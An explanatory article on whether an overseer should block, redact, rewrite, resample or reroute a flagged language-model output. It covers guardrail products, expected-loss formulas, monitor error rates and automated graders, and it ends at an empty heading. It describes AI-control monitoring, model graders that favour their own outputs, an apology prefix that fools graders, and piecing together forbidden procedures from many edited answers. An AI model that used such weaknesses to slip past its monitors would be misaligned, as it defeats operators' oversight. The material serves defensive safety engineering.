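# When an overseer should edit a model's output instead of blocking it

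## What an overseer can do with a flagged output

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Companies use these models to answer customers, write software and operate other programs, but the models sometimes produce output that nobody should receive, such as instructions for a weapon, a stranger's bank details or code with a hidden fault. Many companies therefore put a check, often called a "guardrail", between the model and the person or program that receives its output.

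An overseer is the person, program or model that decides what happens to another model's output. Its monitor is the part that judges outputs, and a flagged output is one that the monitor has marked as harmful or suspect, rightly or wrongly. The simplest response is to withhold the text and send a refusal, but the overseer can also cut out the offending part, reword it, or have the answer written again. The original is the output before any edit.

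### One answer on its way to a customer

Suppose a customer asks a delivery company's assistant where her parcel is. The system looks up the delivery records for her street and gives them to the model with her question, and the model writes: "Your parcel is with your neighbour at number 14. You can ring her on 555-0142 to collect it." The neighbour, also a customer, never agreed to share her number. Systems that feed stored documents to a model constantly run this risk. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), a design for one such system, includes a scan of each response for personal data, because a model might repeat a patient's diagnosis or a customer's account number from the passages it received.

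Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives companies access to AI models, offers a check called a guardrail, which AWS describes in *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. The guardrail first evaluates the customer's question and returns a prepared message if the question fails. If the question passes, the guardrail evaluates the model's response against every policy the operator has configured. A response that violates none of them goes to the application unchanged. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces the response with a prepared message or masks the sensitive information in it, depending on the configuration.

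Whether an output is flagged depends on both the monitor's score and the threshold the operator sets. Amazon Bedrock's content filters grade their confidence that a text contains hate, insults, violence or other harmful content as none, low, medium or high. The operator separately sets each filter's strength. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at low strength blocks only text it classes as harmful with high confidence. Medium strength also blocks medium-confidence cases, and high strength blocks low-confidence cases as well. So the same sentence, with the same grade, can reach one company's customers and be blocked at another.

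Other systems have rules for choosing what to do with a flagged output. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university's assistant that answers questions about academic policy. A guardrail reads each draft answer, automatically corrects minor violations, and rejects drafts with major ones.

An overseer can do all of this only while it still holds the text. Many assistants display an answer piece by piece while the model is writing it, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for handling this. In the synchronous mode, the default, the guardrail holds back each piece until it has scanned it, which adds some delay. In the asynchronous mode, the pieces go out immediately and the scan runs behind them, so the neighbour's number could be on the customer's screen before the guardrail finds it. Bedrock does not support masking in that mode. Even when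 the guardrail scans text before releasing it, part of an answer can go out before the guardrail finds a problem. The software company Redpanda sells a gateway that applies Bedrock's guardrails to models from other providers. Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work* (2026) explains that the gateway releases streamed text in batches, so if the guardrail blocks the fourth batch, the customer has already read the first three.

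### The five responses

Suppose the overseer has the whole reply about the parcel in hand, and the monitor has flagged it. Five responses are open.

| Response | What the overseer does | What the customer might read |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Withholds the whole output and returns a refusal or an error | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Redact | Removes or masks the identified part and leaves the rest as it was | "Your parcel is with your neighbour at number 14. You can ring her on {PHONE} to collect it." |
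| Rewrite | Replaces the output, or passages of it, with new content meant to keep what was harmless | "Your parcel is with your neighbour at number 14. Please knock there to collect it." |
| Resample | Discards the output and draws another from the same model | "We left your parcel at number 14 this morning." |
| Fallback | Discards the output and has a different, usually less capable, model answer | "A neighbour at number 14 has your parcel." |

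Blocking the output protects the neighbour but leaves the customer without her parcel. Redacting it gives her what she needs but leaves an obvious gap in the second sentence. The rewritten version reads better, but the person or system that rewrote it added the advice to knock, which wasn't in the model's output.

Resampling works because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a second attempt at the same question can produce a different answer. But the model still has the delivery records, including the phone number, and may give the same answer again, so the monitor has to check the new one too. Fallback also does little for the neighbour if the second model receives the same records. It makes more sense when the danger comes from the first model's capabilities. Anthropic uses it this way for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. When a safety check blocks a request on a subject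 such as offensive hacking, the system may run the request again on one of Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the user will see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Many of these switches happen before the first model has written anything, so there is no output to edit.

A model can also withhold part of what the customer asked for on its own, without an overseer editing its output. This is called partial compliance.

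In practice the responses overlap a little. The software library Guardrails AI lets a developer choose what happens when an output fails a check, and the options listed in its *Error and Remediation* are close to the five responses. "Refrain" returns nothing and "exception" raises an error, so both are blocks. "Filter" drops the failed field of a structured record and returns the others, which is redaction. "Fix" alters the output by a programmed rule. "Reask" asks the model for another output with a prompt that lists the criteria the last one failed, so it is a resample with a hint. In the documentation's example, "fix" turns the rude output "damn you!" into "you!", which is inoffensive but useless. Whether a redacted output is still useful depends on how much of its value was outside the removed part.

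Another model often rewrites the flagged output. Microsoft offers a preview feature that finds statements in an answer that the source documents don't support and corrects them using those documents. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes a system that acts when an output scores below a set threshold. Either a safety-tuned model rewrites the text, guided by feedback on which criteria the text failed and why, or the system returns that feedback so that the original model or a different one can do the rewriting. A rewrite by the original model differs from a resample because it starts from the flagged text instead of starting again from the customer's question.

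AI control is research on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the safeguards. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2024) proposed having a weaker but trusted model edit the code that a stronger, untrusted model writes. They found that this did substantially better than the simple methods they compared it with.

### The options in Amazon Bedrock

Commercial products do not always offer the full range. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions for the operator to choose from:

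- **Block** replaces the content with a prepared message.
- **Mask** replaces the sensitive item with a tag for its type, such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}.
- **Detect** changes nothing and reports what the guardrail found.

Bedrock can mask text only through its filters for sensitive information. If the assistant's reply contains a phone number, the operator can have the number masked. If an otherwise helpful page contains one hateful sentence, Bedrock will either block the reply or let it through with a report. This is probably because a phone number has a clear beginning and end, and the sentence around it still makes sense without it. Hate or violent content often runs through a whole passage, so deleting the worst words may leave some of the meaning in place. Bedrock has no built-in option to rewrite, resample or use a fallback, though an operator can build any of these around it.

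The operator picks an action for each type of personal data, and can choose differently for questions and for answers. A company might mask phone numbers and block anything that contains a password. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* ("PII" is personally identifiable information) gives an example use for each action: blocking for general questions about public documents, where personal data shouldn't appear, and masking for summaries of calls between customers and service agents, where personal data appears constantly but the summary is still useful.

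Detect mode lets an operator test a guardrail before allowing it to block text. In AWS's example, an operator has set the violence filter to high strength. The report shows that the filter detected violence in a text with only low confidence, and that it would have blocked the text if blocking had been turned on. If the operator thinks the text is harmless, they can lower the filter's strength to let it through.

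### Why a flag is not proof

An output that the monitor flags is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive if it is harmless. A harmful output that the monitor misses is a false negative.

The delivery company will soon see false positives. Suppose the assistant gives another customer the company's own helpline number. Bedrock's filter has a type for phone numbers, so it correctly detects the helpline, but the type alone doesn't show that the customer should have this number. In other cases the detection itself is wrong. AWS describes the filter as probabilistic and dependent on context, and gives the example of a string of digits that could be a user ID or an encryption key depending on the words around it.

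How far to trust a flag also depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 replies leak a number, that the monitor catches 95% of the leaks, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. It will flag 19 real leaks and about 100 harmless replies, so only about 16% of its flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful outputs that the monitor flags and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

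*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If half of the replies contained a leak, about 99% of the same monitor's flags would be right. These figures are invented, but any monitor's flags are more often wrong when what it looks for is rare, and most operators hope that serious harm is rare. This is one reason the choice of response matters, since the recipient of a wrongly flagged answer loses all of it if the overseer blocks it but only part of it if the overseer redacts it.

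Some operators accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. As a safety margin, its checks also stop some requests that are very likely benign. The company retrained the biology check in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also reports that the new check still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the requests flagged earlier were ones the company was willing to answer. OpenAI expects its checks on hacking-related use to affect only a small portion of traffic, but its *Cybersecurity checks* warns that they may flag legitimate security research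 while the company is still calibrating them.

Better engineering can reduce these errors, but for some policies it cannot remove them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a program can guard this model perfectly, blocking everything a policy forbids and nothing it allows, if and only if some algorithm can tell whether any given output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm could serve as the guard, and a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm, since it blocks an output exactly when the output breaks the policy. For some precisely stated policies, no such algorithm exists. One example is a ban on programs that would run forever, because Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can identify them. A guard that blocks everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many outputs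 that it permits. Other policies can be enforced perfectly, such as a ban on a fixed list of phone numbers, which a guard can check by comparing strings. The false positives in biology have a more ordinary cause, a classifier with its boundary in the wrong place.

A true positive shows only that the output was harmful. The model that gave out the neighbour's number may have copied it from the lookup result.

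### Who an edit affects

An edit affects the recipient first. A customer who reads "{PHONE}" can see that something is missing and ask about it, but the smooth rewrite gives no sign of a change. Some systems offer silent edits, which are changes the recipient is not told about, as a setting. In the *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* design, a check looks for claims that it cannot trace to any source passage, and the operator can have them silently removed, marked "not verified" or sent to a human reviewer. The check catches about 12 to 15% of the claims in unfiltered output from one small model. A claim with no source may still be true, so silent removal can delete correct information without the reader's knowledge.

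A program often processes the output next. Suppose the delivery company's app turns the phone number in each reply into a "call" button. If a tag in curly brackets has replaced the number, the button will fail unless a developer has planned for it. The AWS guardrail's report to the application includes the original value alongside the masked text, so that the application can use it in its own logic. However, Bedrock's filter does not check the text that a model passes to a tool, such as one that writes a file or sends a message. The neighbour's number could be masked in the assistant's reply to the customer but sent unmasked in a text message.

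Engineers, auditors and safety researchers who later review the model's behaviour need to know what it wrote, which the delivered text no longer shows. Records of the intervention help. Redpanda's audit log lists each block or mask that its gateway carries out and the guardrail responsible. For developers who use fallback, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a record of every attempt, including the one that the first model declined. At the delivery company, a reviewer with only the masked replies could not tell a leaked number from the helpline's. If nobody counts how often the overseer masks the neighbour's number, the company may never find out that its lookup is giving the model other people's records.

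## Choosing between an edit and a block

An edit makes sense when the recipient can use what remains and very little of the harm gets through. Five questions decide most cases:

1. Can the overseer separate the harmful part from the rest?
2. How bad is it if some harm gets through anyway?
3. How likely is the flag to be right?
4. Can somebody, or some program, check the edit?
5. Is there time for all this before delivery?

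The order saves work, because a bad enough answer to an early question makes the later ones unnecessary. An overseer can easily cut the neighbour's phone number out of the message about the parcel, but a recipe for a poison is much harder to make safe by cutting. The ingredients, the quantities and the order of the steps each add to the danger, and a reader may be able to fill in whichever one the overseer removes.

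Automated monitors give limited help in separating the unsafe part of an output from the rest. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Three other large models had already labelled each text and copied out the words that justified the label. Only a few of the guards explain their verdicts. On final answers, the best of these, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 13.7% for overlap between its evidence and the reference words, where 100% would be a perfect match. The score may be low partly because it counts shared words, so a wordy explanation loses marks even when it points to the right sentence. Even so, an overseer could not safely pass these explanations to a tool that deletes whatever they mention.

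The severity of the possible harm can be enough to decide between an edit and a block. Leaking a neighbour's phone number is a nuisance to one person, who can change the number. Working instructions for a nerve agent could kill many people, and nobody can take them back once they are out.

Doubt about a flag is a reason to edit, because editing a harmless output usually does less damage than blocking it. How an edit can be checked depends on the material. A short script can confirm that no phone number remains in a message, but another model usually has to judge whether a rewritten chemistry answer still helps a poisoner.

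An edit delays delivery by one step, and a check adds another. Those delays are acceptable for a summary that somebody will read tomorrow, but not for a voice assistant in mid-conversation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a lightweight probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This uses about 1% more computing. Running an editor only on flagged outputs saves computing in the same way, but anyone whose answer is edited still waits the full time.

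### Comparing the two losses

If these questions leave the choice open, the overseer can compare the expected loss per flagged output:

Loss from blocking = (1 − *p*)*B*

Loss from editing = *prH* + (1 − *p*)*dB* + *mM* + *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a flagged output is harmful. (The earlier calculation used *p* for the share of all outputs that are harmful, which is usually much smaller.) *B* is the loss from withholding a good output, so a block loses *B* whenever the flag is wrong. Editing can cause four kinds of loss. A harmful output stays harmful with probability *r*, the residual harm rate, and then does harm *H*. A good output loses a share *d* of its value. Any edited output misleads its reader with probability *m*, causing a loss *M*. The edit itself takes computing, staff time and delay, which together count as a loss *c*.

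In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs, 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of those and 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is another 198. So 90 of the 288 flags are correct, and *p* is 0.3125.

This example sets *B* to 1, so every other loss is measured against the loss from withholding one good answer. It sets *H* to 50, meaning that the operator would give up fifty good answers to stop one harmful one. It also assumes that an edit removes a fifth of a good answer's value (*d* = 0.2), that 2% of edits mislead somebody (*m* = 0.02) with a loss of 5 each time (*M* = 5), and that making any edit adds a loss of 0.01.

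Blocking then costs 0.69 per flagged output. With an editor that leaves 5% of harmful outputs harmful, editing costs 0.78 + 0.14 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 1.03, and the overseer should block. With a better editor that leaves only 2%, the first term falls to 0.31 and the total to 0.56, so editing wins. The two responses cost the same when

*r* = [(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*B* − *mM* − *c*] / (*pH*),

which is 0.44 / 15.625, or about 2.8%.

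| Harm *H* | Loss from blocking | Loss from editing, *r* = 5% | Loss from editing, *r* = 2% | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 2.8% |
| 500 | 0.69 | 8.06 | 3.37 | 0.28% |

If the harm is ten times as bad, the loss from blocking stays the same, but the tolerable failure rate falls to a tenth. The editor that was good enough at *H* = 50 now causes nearly five times as much loss as a block. If the harm is a thousand times as bad as the first, the editor can fail no more than about once in 36,000 harmful outputs, and nobody is likely to demonstrate that by testing.

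The value of *p* matters almost as much. If only 5% of flags are right, editing at *H* = 50 breaks even with blocking at *r* = 26%, so even a fairly poor editor is better than a block. If more than about 86% are right, blocking is better than even a perfect editor on these figures, because there are too few good answers to rescue and the risk of misleading people remains. An operator whose monitor gives confidence scores might therefore block outputs flagged with high confidence and edit those flagged with low confidence. Sending the output unchanged has an expected loss of *pH*, or 15.6 in the example. With the 2% editor available, sending it unchanged has the lowest expected loss only if fewer than about 0.6% of flags are right.

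### How often guardrails are wrong

Published figures for a monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right, usually come from test sets with a much higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests a guard model called LR-Guard on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and harmless lookalikes. LR-Guard missed 3.3% of the harmful cases and flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 99%, so about nine in ten of the test cases must have been harmful. If only 1% had been harmful, with the same error rates, fewer than a tenth of its flags would have been right.

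Precision is hard to maintain when harm is rare. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), attacks become ten times rarer, and the defence has to cut its false alarms tenfold to keep precision at about 47%. The paper also suggests a less demanding remedy: running the check only at high-value moments, such as a large bank transfer, where attacks make up a larger share of events.

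Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured a commercial service, Tuteliq Detect, which screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. A software company commissioned the study. On 1,410 artificial English messages, the service flagged 88.6% of the harmful ones and 1.3% of the harmless ones. The harmless messages were deliberately difficult, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning, so everyday traffic might cause fewer false alarms. The detection rate may also overstate how well the service works, because two families of language model wrote nearly all the messages, and the service caught only 19 of 28 harmful ones in a small batch from a third family. Tuzhykov also ran every case three times, including those in Ukrainian and mixed languages, and the service gave inconsistent decisions on 3.2% of them.

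The table compares losses using these error rates, assuming that 1% of outputs are harmful and keeping the other values from the example. For YuFeng-XGuard-8B, it uses the error rates that Wu and colleagues measured on final answers.

| Monitor | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 2% | 31% | 2.8% |
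| Tuteliq Detect, English | 88.6% | 1.3% | 41% | 1.8% |
| LR-Guard | 96.7% | 9.05% | 9.7% | 13% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 89.4% | 14.8% | 5.8% | 22% |

The rates come from different tests, so the table does not rank the products. It does show that editing is easier to justify when a monitor flags too readily, since most of the edited outputs were harmless. The estimates are also uncertain. For Tuteliq Detect at 1% prevalence, Tuzhykov's cautious lower bounds on the share of flags that are correct range from 8.3% for social engineering to 20% for romance scams and gambling harm.

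A monitor's stated confidence is a poor substitute for *p*. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared guard models' confidence with how often they were right. The average gap was 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards in the comparison, and 0.088 for the researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard. They also tested guards on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard, another accurate guard, wrongly flagged 23% of these, Llama Guard 3 about 5%, and the smallest Granite Guardian model 72%. An operator whose users often talk about pests, medicines or crime novels will see more false positives than a general test predicts.

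A low refusal rate does not determine *p* either. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on Anthropic's two-stage system, reports that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, so false positives make up at most 5 in every 10,000 exchanges. But anywhere from none to all five of those refusals could be mistakes, and the right response to a flag depends on how many are.

### Trying an editor before it replaces a block

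The operator can measure all of this before any customer sees an edit. AWS offers a detect mode that delivers every flagged output unchanged, which suits a new filter for mild harms but not an operator that already blocks something dangerous. That operator can keep sending customers the same refusals while running the editor on each blocked output and storing the original with the edited version.

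People then label the originals as harmful or harmless without seeing the edits. The
share labeled harmful, measured on the operator's own traffic, is *p*. *r* is measured on the edits of harmful originals, *d* on the edits of harmless ones, and *m* on both.

At the rates in the example, the operator needs about 16,600 outputs, and has to label about 480 flags, to collect 149 harmful outputs. This could take months for rare harms, so the trial should also use known harmful outputs from past incidents, from staff who attack the system on purpose, and from other models. These should be varied, because error rates differ widely between kinds of text. Tuteliq Detect caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of reports by third parties about harm in progress, although Tuzhykov sent those reports without a setting that the service offers for them. A test set with only perpetrators'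 messages would not have shown the lower rate. The people who tune the editor should not see the cases used to test it.

Measuring *d* requires a grader who knows what the recipient wanted. The grader reads the request, lists what the original supplied and counts how much of it remains after the edit. Testing for harm alone isn't enough. In one of Lek and colleagues' demonstrations, their prompt-editing system changed a request for the best ways to end the world into a request for the best ways to understand the universe. The new text is harmless but has almost nothing to do with the original.

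To estimate *m*, the operator can ask readers factual questions after they read an edited answer, and count the wrong beliefs that the original would not have caused. For example, if an edit removes "no more than" from "take no more than two tablets", the reader will get a question about the dose wrong. Estimates from small samples are imprecise. Three misleading edits in 150 give an estimate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 5.7%. As *m* rises across that range, the break-even *r* in the example falls from 3.2% to 1.6%, so the operator can't tell from this sample whether an editor with a residual harm rate of 2% passes.

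### How many harmful cases a test needs

Suppose an editor handles every harmful case in a test correctly. If its true residual harm rate is *r*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *r* is below 2%, the operator needs enough cases that a 2% editor would get through them all less than 5% of the time:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3.

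That makes 149 harmful cases without a failure, not counting harmless outputs that the monitor flagged by mistake. At *H* = 500, where the break-even rate is 0.28%, the same calculation gives 1,063 cases.

A single failure in testing sharply raises the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates test sizes for a different purpose, certifying that a control program fails less than 5% of the time, at 90% confidence. Certification takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. For a 2% limit at 95% confidence, the numbers are 149, 236 and 313.

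These figures hold only if the operator fixes the size of the test in advance. A team that plans 149 cases, sees a failure and keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable has less than 95% confidence in it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on a related quantity, the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid throughout the test with high probability, so testers can check it after every case and stop when it drops below their limit. For an editor, an unseen kind of failure might be a phone number spelled out in words.

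*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about releasing a whole model. It bases the required strength of evidence on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If a regulator considers it a hundred times worse, and initially considers safe and unsafe equally likely, a clean result needs at least 915 tests for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. Grave harms are often rare as well, so the cases where an operator most needs proof are the ones that require the most tests.

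### How far to trust an automated grader

Reading hundreds of edited answers is slow, so operators will want a language model to do it. The model that made the edits is the worst candidate for this job. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions. Models rated the same action as safer when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output than when a user presented it afresh. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions. In another, the chance that a model rated a working patch above a broken one fell from 99% to 89%. Just telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias was weak or absent when models rated work that others had produced, so a test on a fixed set of examples can miss it.

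A separate grader in a new conversation avoids the worst of this, but a model from the same company may still favor the output. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) had four models grade medical answers, including their own, and found that they graded their own provider's answers somewhat more leniently, even after adjusting for general leniency. In a sample of 50 answers, the four graders accepted between 66% and 84% as suitably cautious, while one independent clinician accepted 52% and another 70%. The graders were more lenient than the first clinician but roughly in line with the second, so an operator needs a written standard as well as a human grader.

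Graders also respond to tone. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer and asked 11 models which version was safer. The correct answer was always that they were equal. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, and most of the others also tended to prefer it, though Command R Plus was nearly neutral. When the graders compared answers from two different models, the apology changed the overall result by at most 15 percentage points. Panels of several graders reduced this bias but didn't remove it. The models tested are now old, but the finding matters for edits because a rewritten answer often begins with "I'm sorry". An editor could get an answer passed by adding those words without changing the dangerous paragraph.

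The reliability of an automated grader can also depend on wording and subject matter. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six models the same answers in six languages and measured how consistently each model judged their safety, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On violence and other plain harms, the scores ran from 0.37 to 0.80. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they ran from 0.09 to 0.58 for five of the models, and the sixth gave every answer the same label. An automated grader is therefore more likely to be reliable for an editor that removes threats than for one that softens investment advice.

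*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most discouraging result. It compared the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels for outputs that various attacks had drawn from four models. On a balanced selection, the judges did little better than chance, and they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. This is partly because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already called harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left the cases where automated judges are most likely to err. The result therefore does not mean that a grader is useless on ordinary text. But edited outputs may be closer to these hard cases, since many keep the vocabulary of a harmful answer without its substance, or the substance without the vocabulary.

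Other studies are more encouraging. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model grader agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time on whether a response broke a given rule, and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that, on 80 examples, two model graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. Both studies used small samples and detailed rubrics, and neither tested edited text. A sensible operator would write a similar rubric and check the grader against human ratings of the editor's output.

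*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out how to use such a check. People and the grader label the same cases, which shows how often the grader is right about each kind. Suppose it catches a share *s* of the edits that are still harmful and wrongly fails a share *e* of the clean ones. If it fails a share *g* of all the edited harmful outputs in the test, then

*r* ≈ (*g* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

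With *s* = 80%, *e* = 1% and *g* = 3%, the estimate of *r* is 2.5%. When *s* and *e* are close together, the grader does little better than chance and the estimate becomes very unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a correction worked out for one model may not hold for another, so sharing it between models needs justification. The same caution applies to two editors with different styles.

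A test with no reported failures is also weaker evidence when the grader misses some failed edits. To conclude that *r* is below 2%, the operator needs 149 harmful cases without a reported failure if the grader catches every failed edit, 186 if it catches 80%, and 299 if it catches half.

The grader that decides when editing stops shouldn't also be used to measure success. Lek and colleagues' system keeps changing words until Qwen3Guard accepts the text or the system reaches its edit limit, and its 60.7% success rate is the share of texts that Qwen3Guard accepted. Each additional attempt gives the grader another chance to pass a harmful text by mistake. If an editor never removes the harm and the grader wrongly passes one bad edit in ten, ten attempts give a 65% chance of a pass, assuming the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar problem in attacks on models, where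 the judge's mistake is to label harmless responses harmful. In one comparison, the attack that tried many responses and kept any the judge labelled harmful looked the most successful, but it ranked last after the researchers corrected for these false alarms.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the value of keeping the harmless part of a harmful output. The parcel reply was a true positive, yet most of it was useful. If keeping the harmless part is worth half as much as a good answer, the break-even *r* in the example rises from 2.8% to 3.8%. When the edit only redacts personal data, the remaining text may be worth nearly as much as a good answer, which is much of the reason masking is so common.

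It also treats every harm as equally bad and every failure as independent. Failures are probably correlated, because disguised or unusual output that causes the editor to make a mistake is likely to cause the grader to make one too. If the worst outputs are also the hardest to edit, multiplying the average *r* by the average *H* understates the loss. Doing the calculation separately for each type of harm helps with this, as long as each type has enough test cases.

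Harmful outputs that the monitor misses cause the same loss whether the overseer edits or blocks flagged outputs, so they don't affect the choice between the two. But they may matter more than that choice. In the example, switching from blocking to the 2% editor reduces the loss by about 37 units per 10,000 outputs, while the ten harmful outputs that the monitor misses cause a loss of 500 units. An operator with a limited budget might do better to improve the monitor.

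The formula also omits the harm of hiding a model's mistakes from its operator, which affects later decisions rather than the person reading the answer.

The comparison's most serious omission is repeated requests. It considers one output at a time, but someone who wants a forbidden procedure can ask for it in many ways and keep every reply. With *r* at 2%, 35 edited answers to harmful requests give about an even chance that at least one is still harmful. The user may also be able to piece the procedure together from successful edits. One edited answer might keep the temperatures, another the list of equipment and a third the order of the steps, each harmless alone and each counted as a success in the operator's test. Refusals leave much less to collect. An operator that edits can limit this by counting flags per user and switching to blocks after the first few, though a user can open a second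 account to avoid the blocks.

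## Redacting the harmful part

Redaction is suitable when the harm is confined to an identifiable part of the output, such as a name, a password or an account number, and the rest is useful without it. An example is a server log that contains one live password.

The overseer first finds the exact span of text to remove. It deletes the span or replaces it with a placeholder such as {EMAIL}, then checks what the remaining text still reveals and whether it still makes sense. Then it delivers the result, ideally with a notice of the change and with the original stored safely. Amazon Bedrock's masking finds the span, replaces it and delivers the result, but an operator who wants the two checks has to build them.

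### Finding the words to remove

Some sensitive items have a fixed format, so a pattern can find them. Orkes' *LLM Task Guardrails*, the documentation of a tool for building automated workflows, gives a rule for card numbers that replaces any run of 13 to 19 digits with "[REDACTED]". The rule also removes the order number from the documentation's test message, "order 1234567890123 has shipped". It would miss a card number typed with spaces. A stricter rule could test the last digit, which card issuers calculate from the others. A random number passes that test only about one time in ten.

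Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes an entity recogniser, a model that uses context to label words as people, places or organisations. According to AWS, the recogniser in Bedrock's filter identifies "Jane Doe Street" as an address, not a person. Recognisers sometimes mask too much or miss a name. *PRvL* (2025), a study of redaction by language models, gives examples of both errors. One prediction masks the restaurant in "I met them at Quantum Bistro near the coast". Another masks the date in "Here's what Jordan emailed on the 22nd" but leaves Jordan's name.

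*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 varied documents. The score rises with the share of clearly sensitive items that a model redacts and falls when the model removes harmless text, and a perfect score is 1. The best small entity recognisers scored 0.58, and the best large general-purpose models, equipped with software tools, scored 0.71. On 48 of the documents, the large models scored 0.81 and people scored 0.77. The task is difficult partly because people disagree about what is private. The 85 participants agreed with the benchmark on 89.4% of the items marked for removal and 94.1% of the text marked to stay, but on only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depends on the situation. For example, a customer's street is harmless in a reply to her but could be dangerous in a reply to her former husband. A detector can't settle such cases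 until the operator has decided who may see what.

An average score also doesn't show how much damage one miss can do. Suppose a recogniser catches each mention of a name with 98% probability, and the name occurs 20 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about a third of such texts would still contain the name. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) reports such a miss in documents that the US Department of Justice released. Officials had redacted a survivor's name throughout the transcript of her testimony, except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. An overseer can easily prevent many such misses by searching the whole text for every other occurrence of a name it has found, including the surname alone.

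Patterns and recognisers look for particular kinds of item, so they are little help when the danger lies in what a passage means. A guard model gives the whole text an unsafe score, and an overseer can try to trace that score back to particular words. Lek and colleagues did this with LLaDA-Guard. The model estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and its score *s* is the difference between the two log-probabilities. To find the words responsible, the researchers masked one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and recomputed the score. The contribution of token *i* is

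Δᵢ = *s* − *s*₋ᵢ,

where *s*₋ᵢ is the score with that token masked. A large positive value means that the text looks much safer without the token.

They tested this on unsafe prompts from three collections. In each round, the system masked the tokens with the largest values and had LLaDA-Guard fill the gaps with words that suit a safe text. Qwen3Guard accepted 37.6% of the edited prompts at the smallest of five editing budgets and 60.7% at the largest. The researchers also tried choosing tokens by attention, a measure of which tokens a model draws on when it produces its verdict. With attention from WildGuard, the best of the other guards at the largest budget, Qwen3Guard accepted 14.0% at the smallest budget and 52.1% at the largest. Attention from LLaDA-Guard itself gave 53.0% at the largest budget, so most of the advantage comes from choosing tokens by masking them one at a time.

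The success rate was 99% on XSTest, 55% on ToxicChat and 17% on OpenAI's moderation set. These average 57.0%, but the paper reports 60.7%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. Cutting words should work best on short questions like XSTest's, where a single word often makes the difference. The experiment edits users' prompts and replaces the words it cuts, so it gives little evidence of how often an overseer could make a model's answer safe by deletion alone. The method also becomes slow on long answers because it rescores the text for every token.

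### What to leave in the gap

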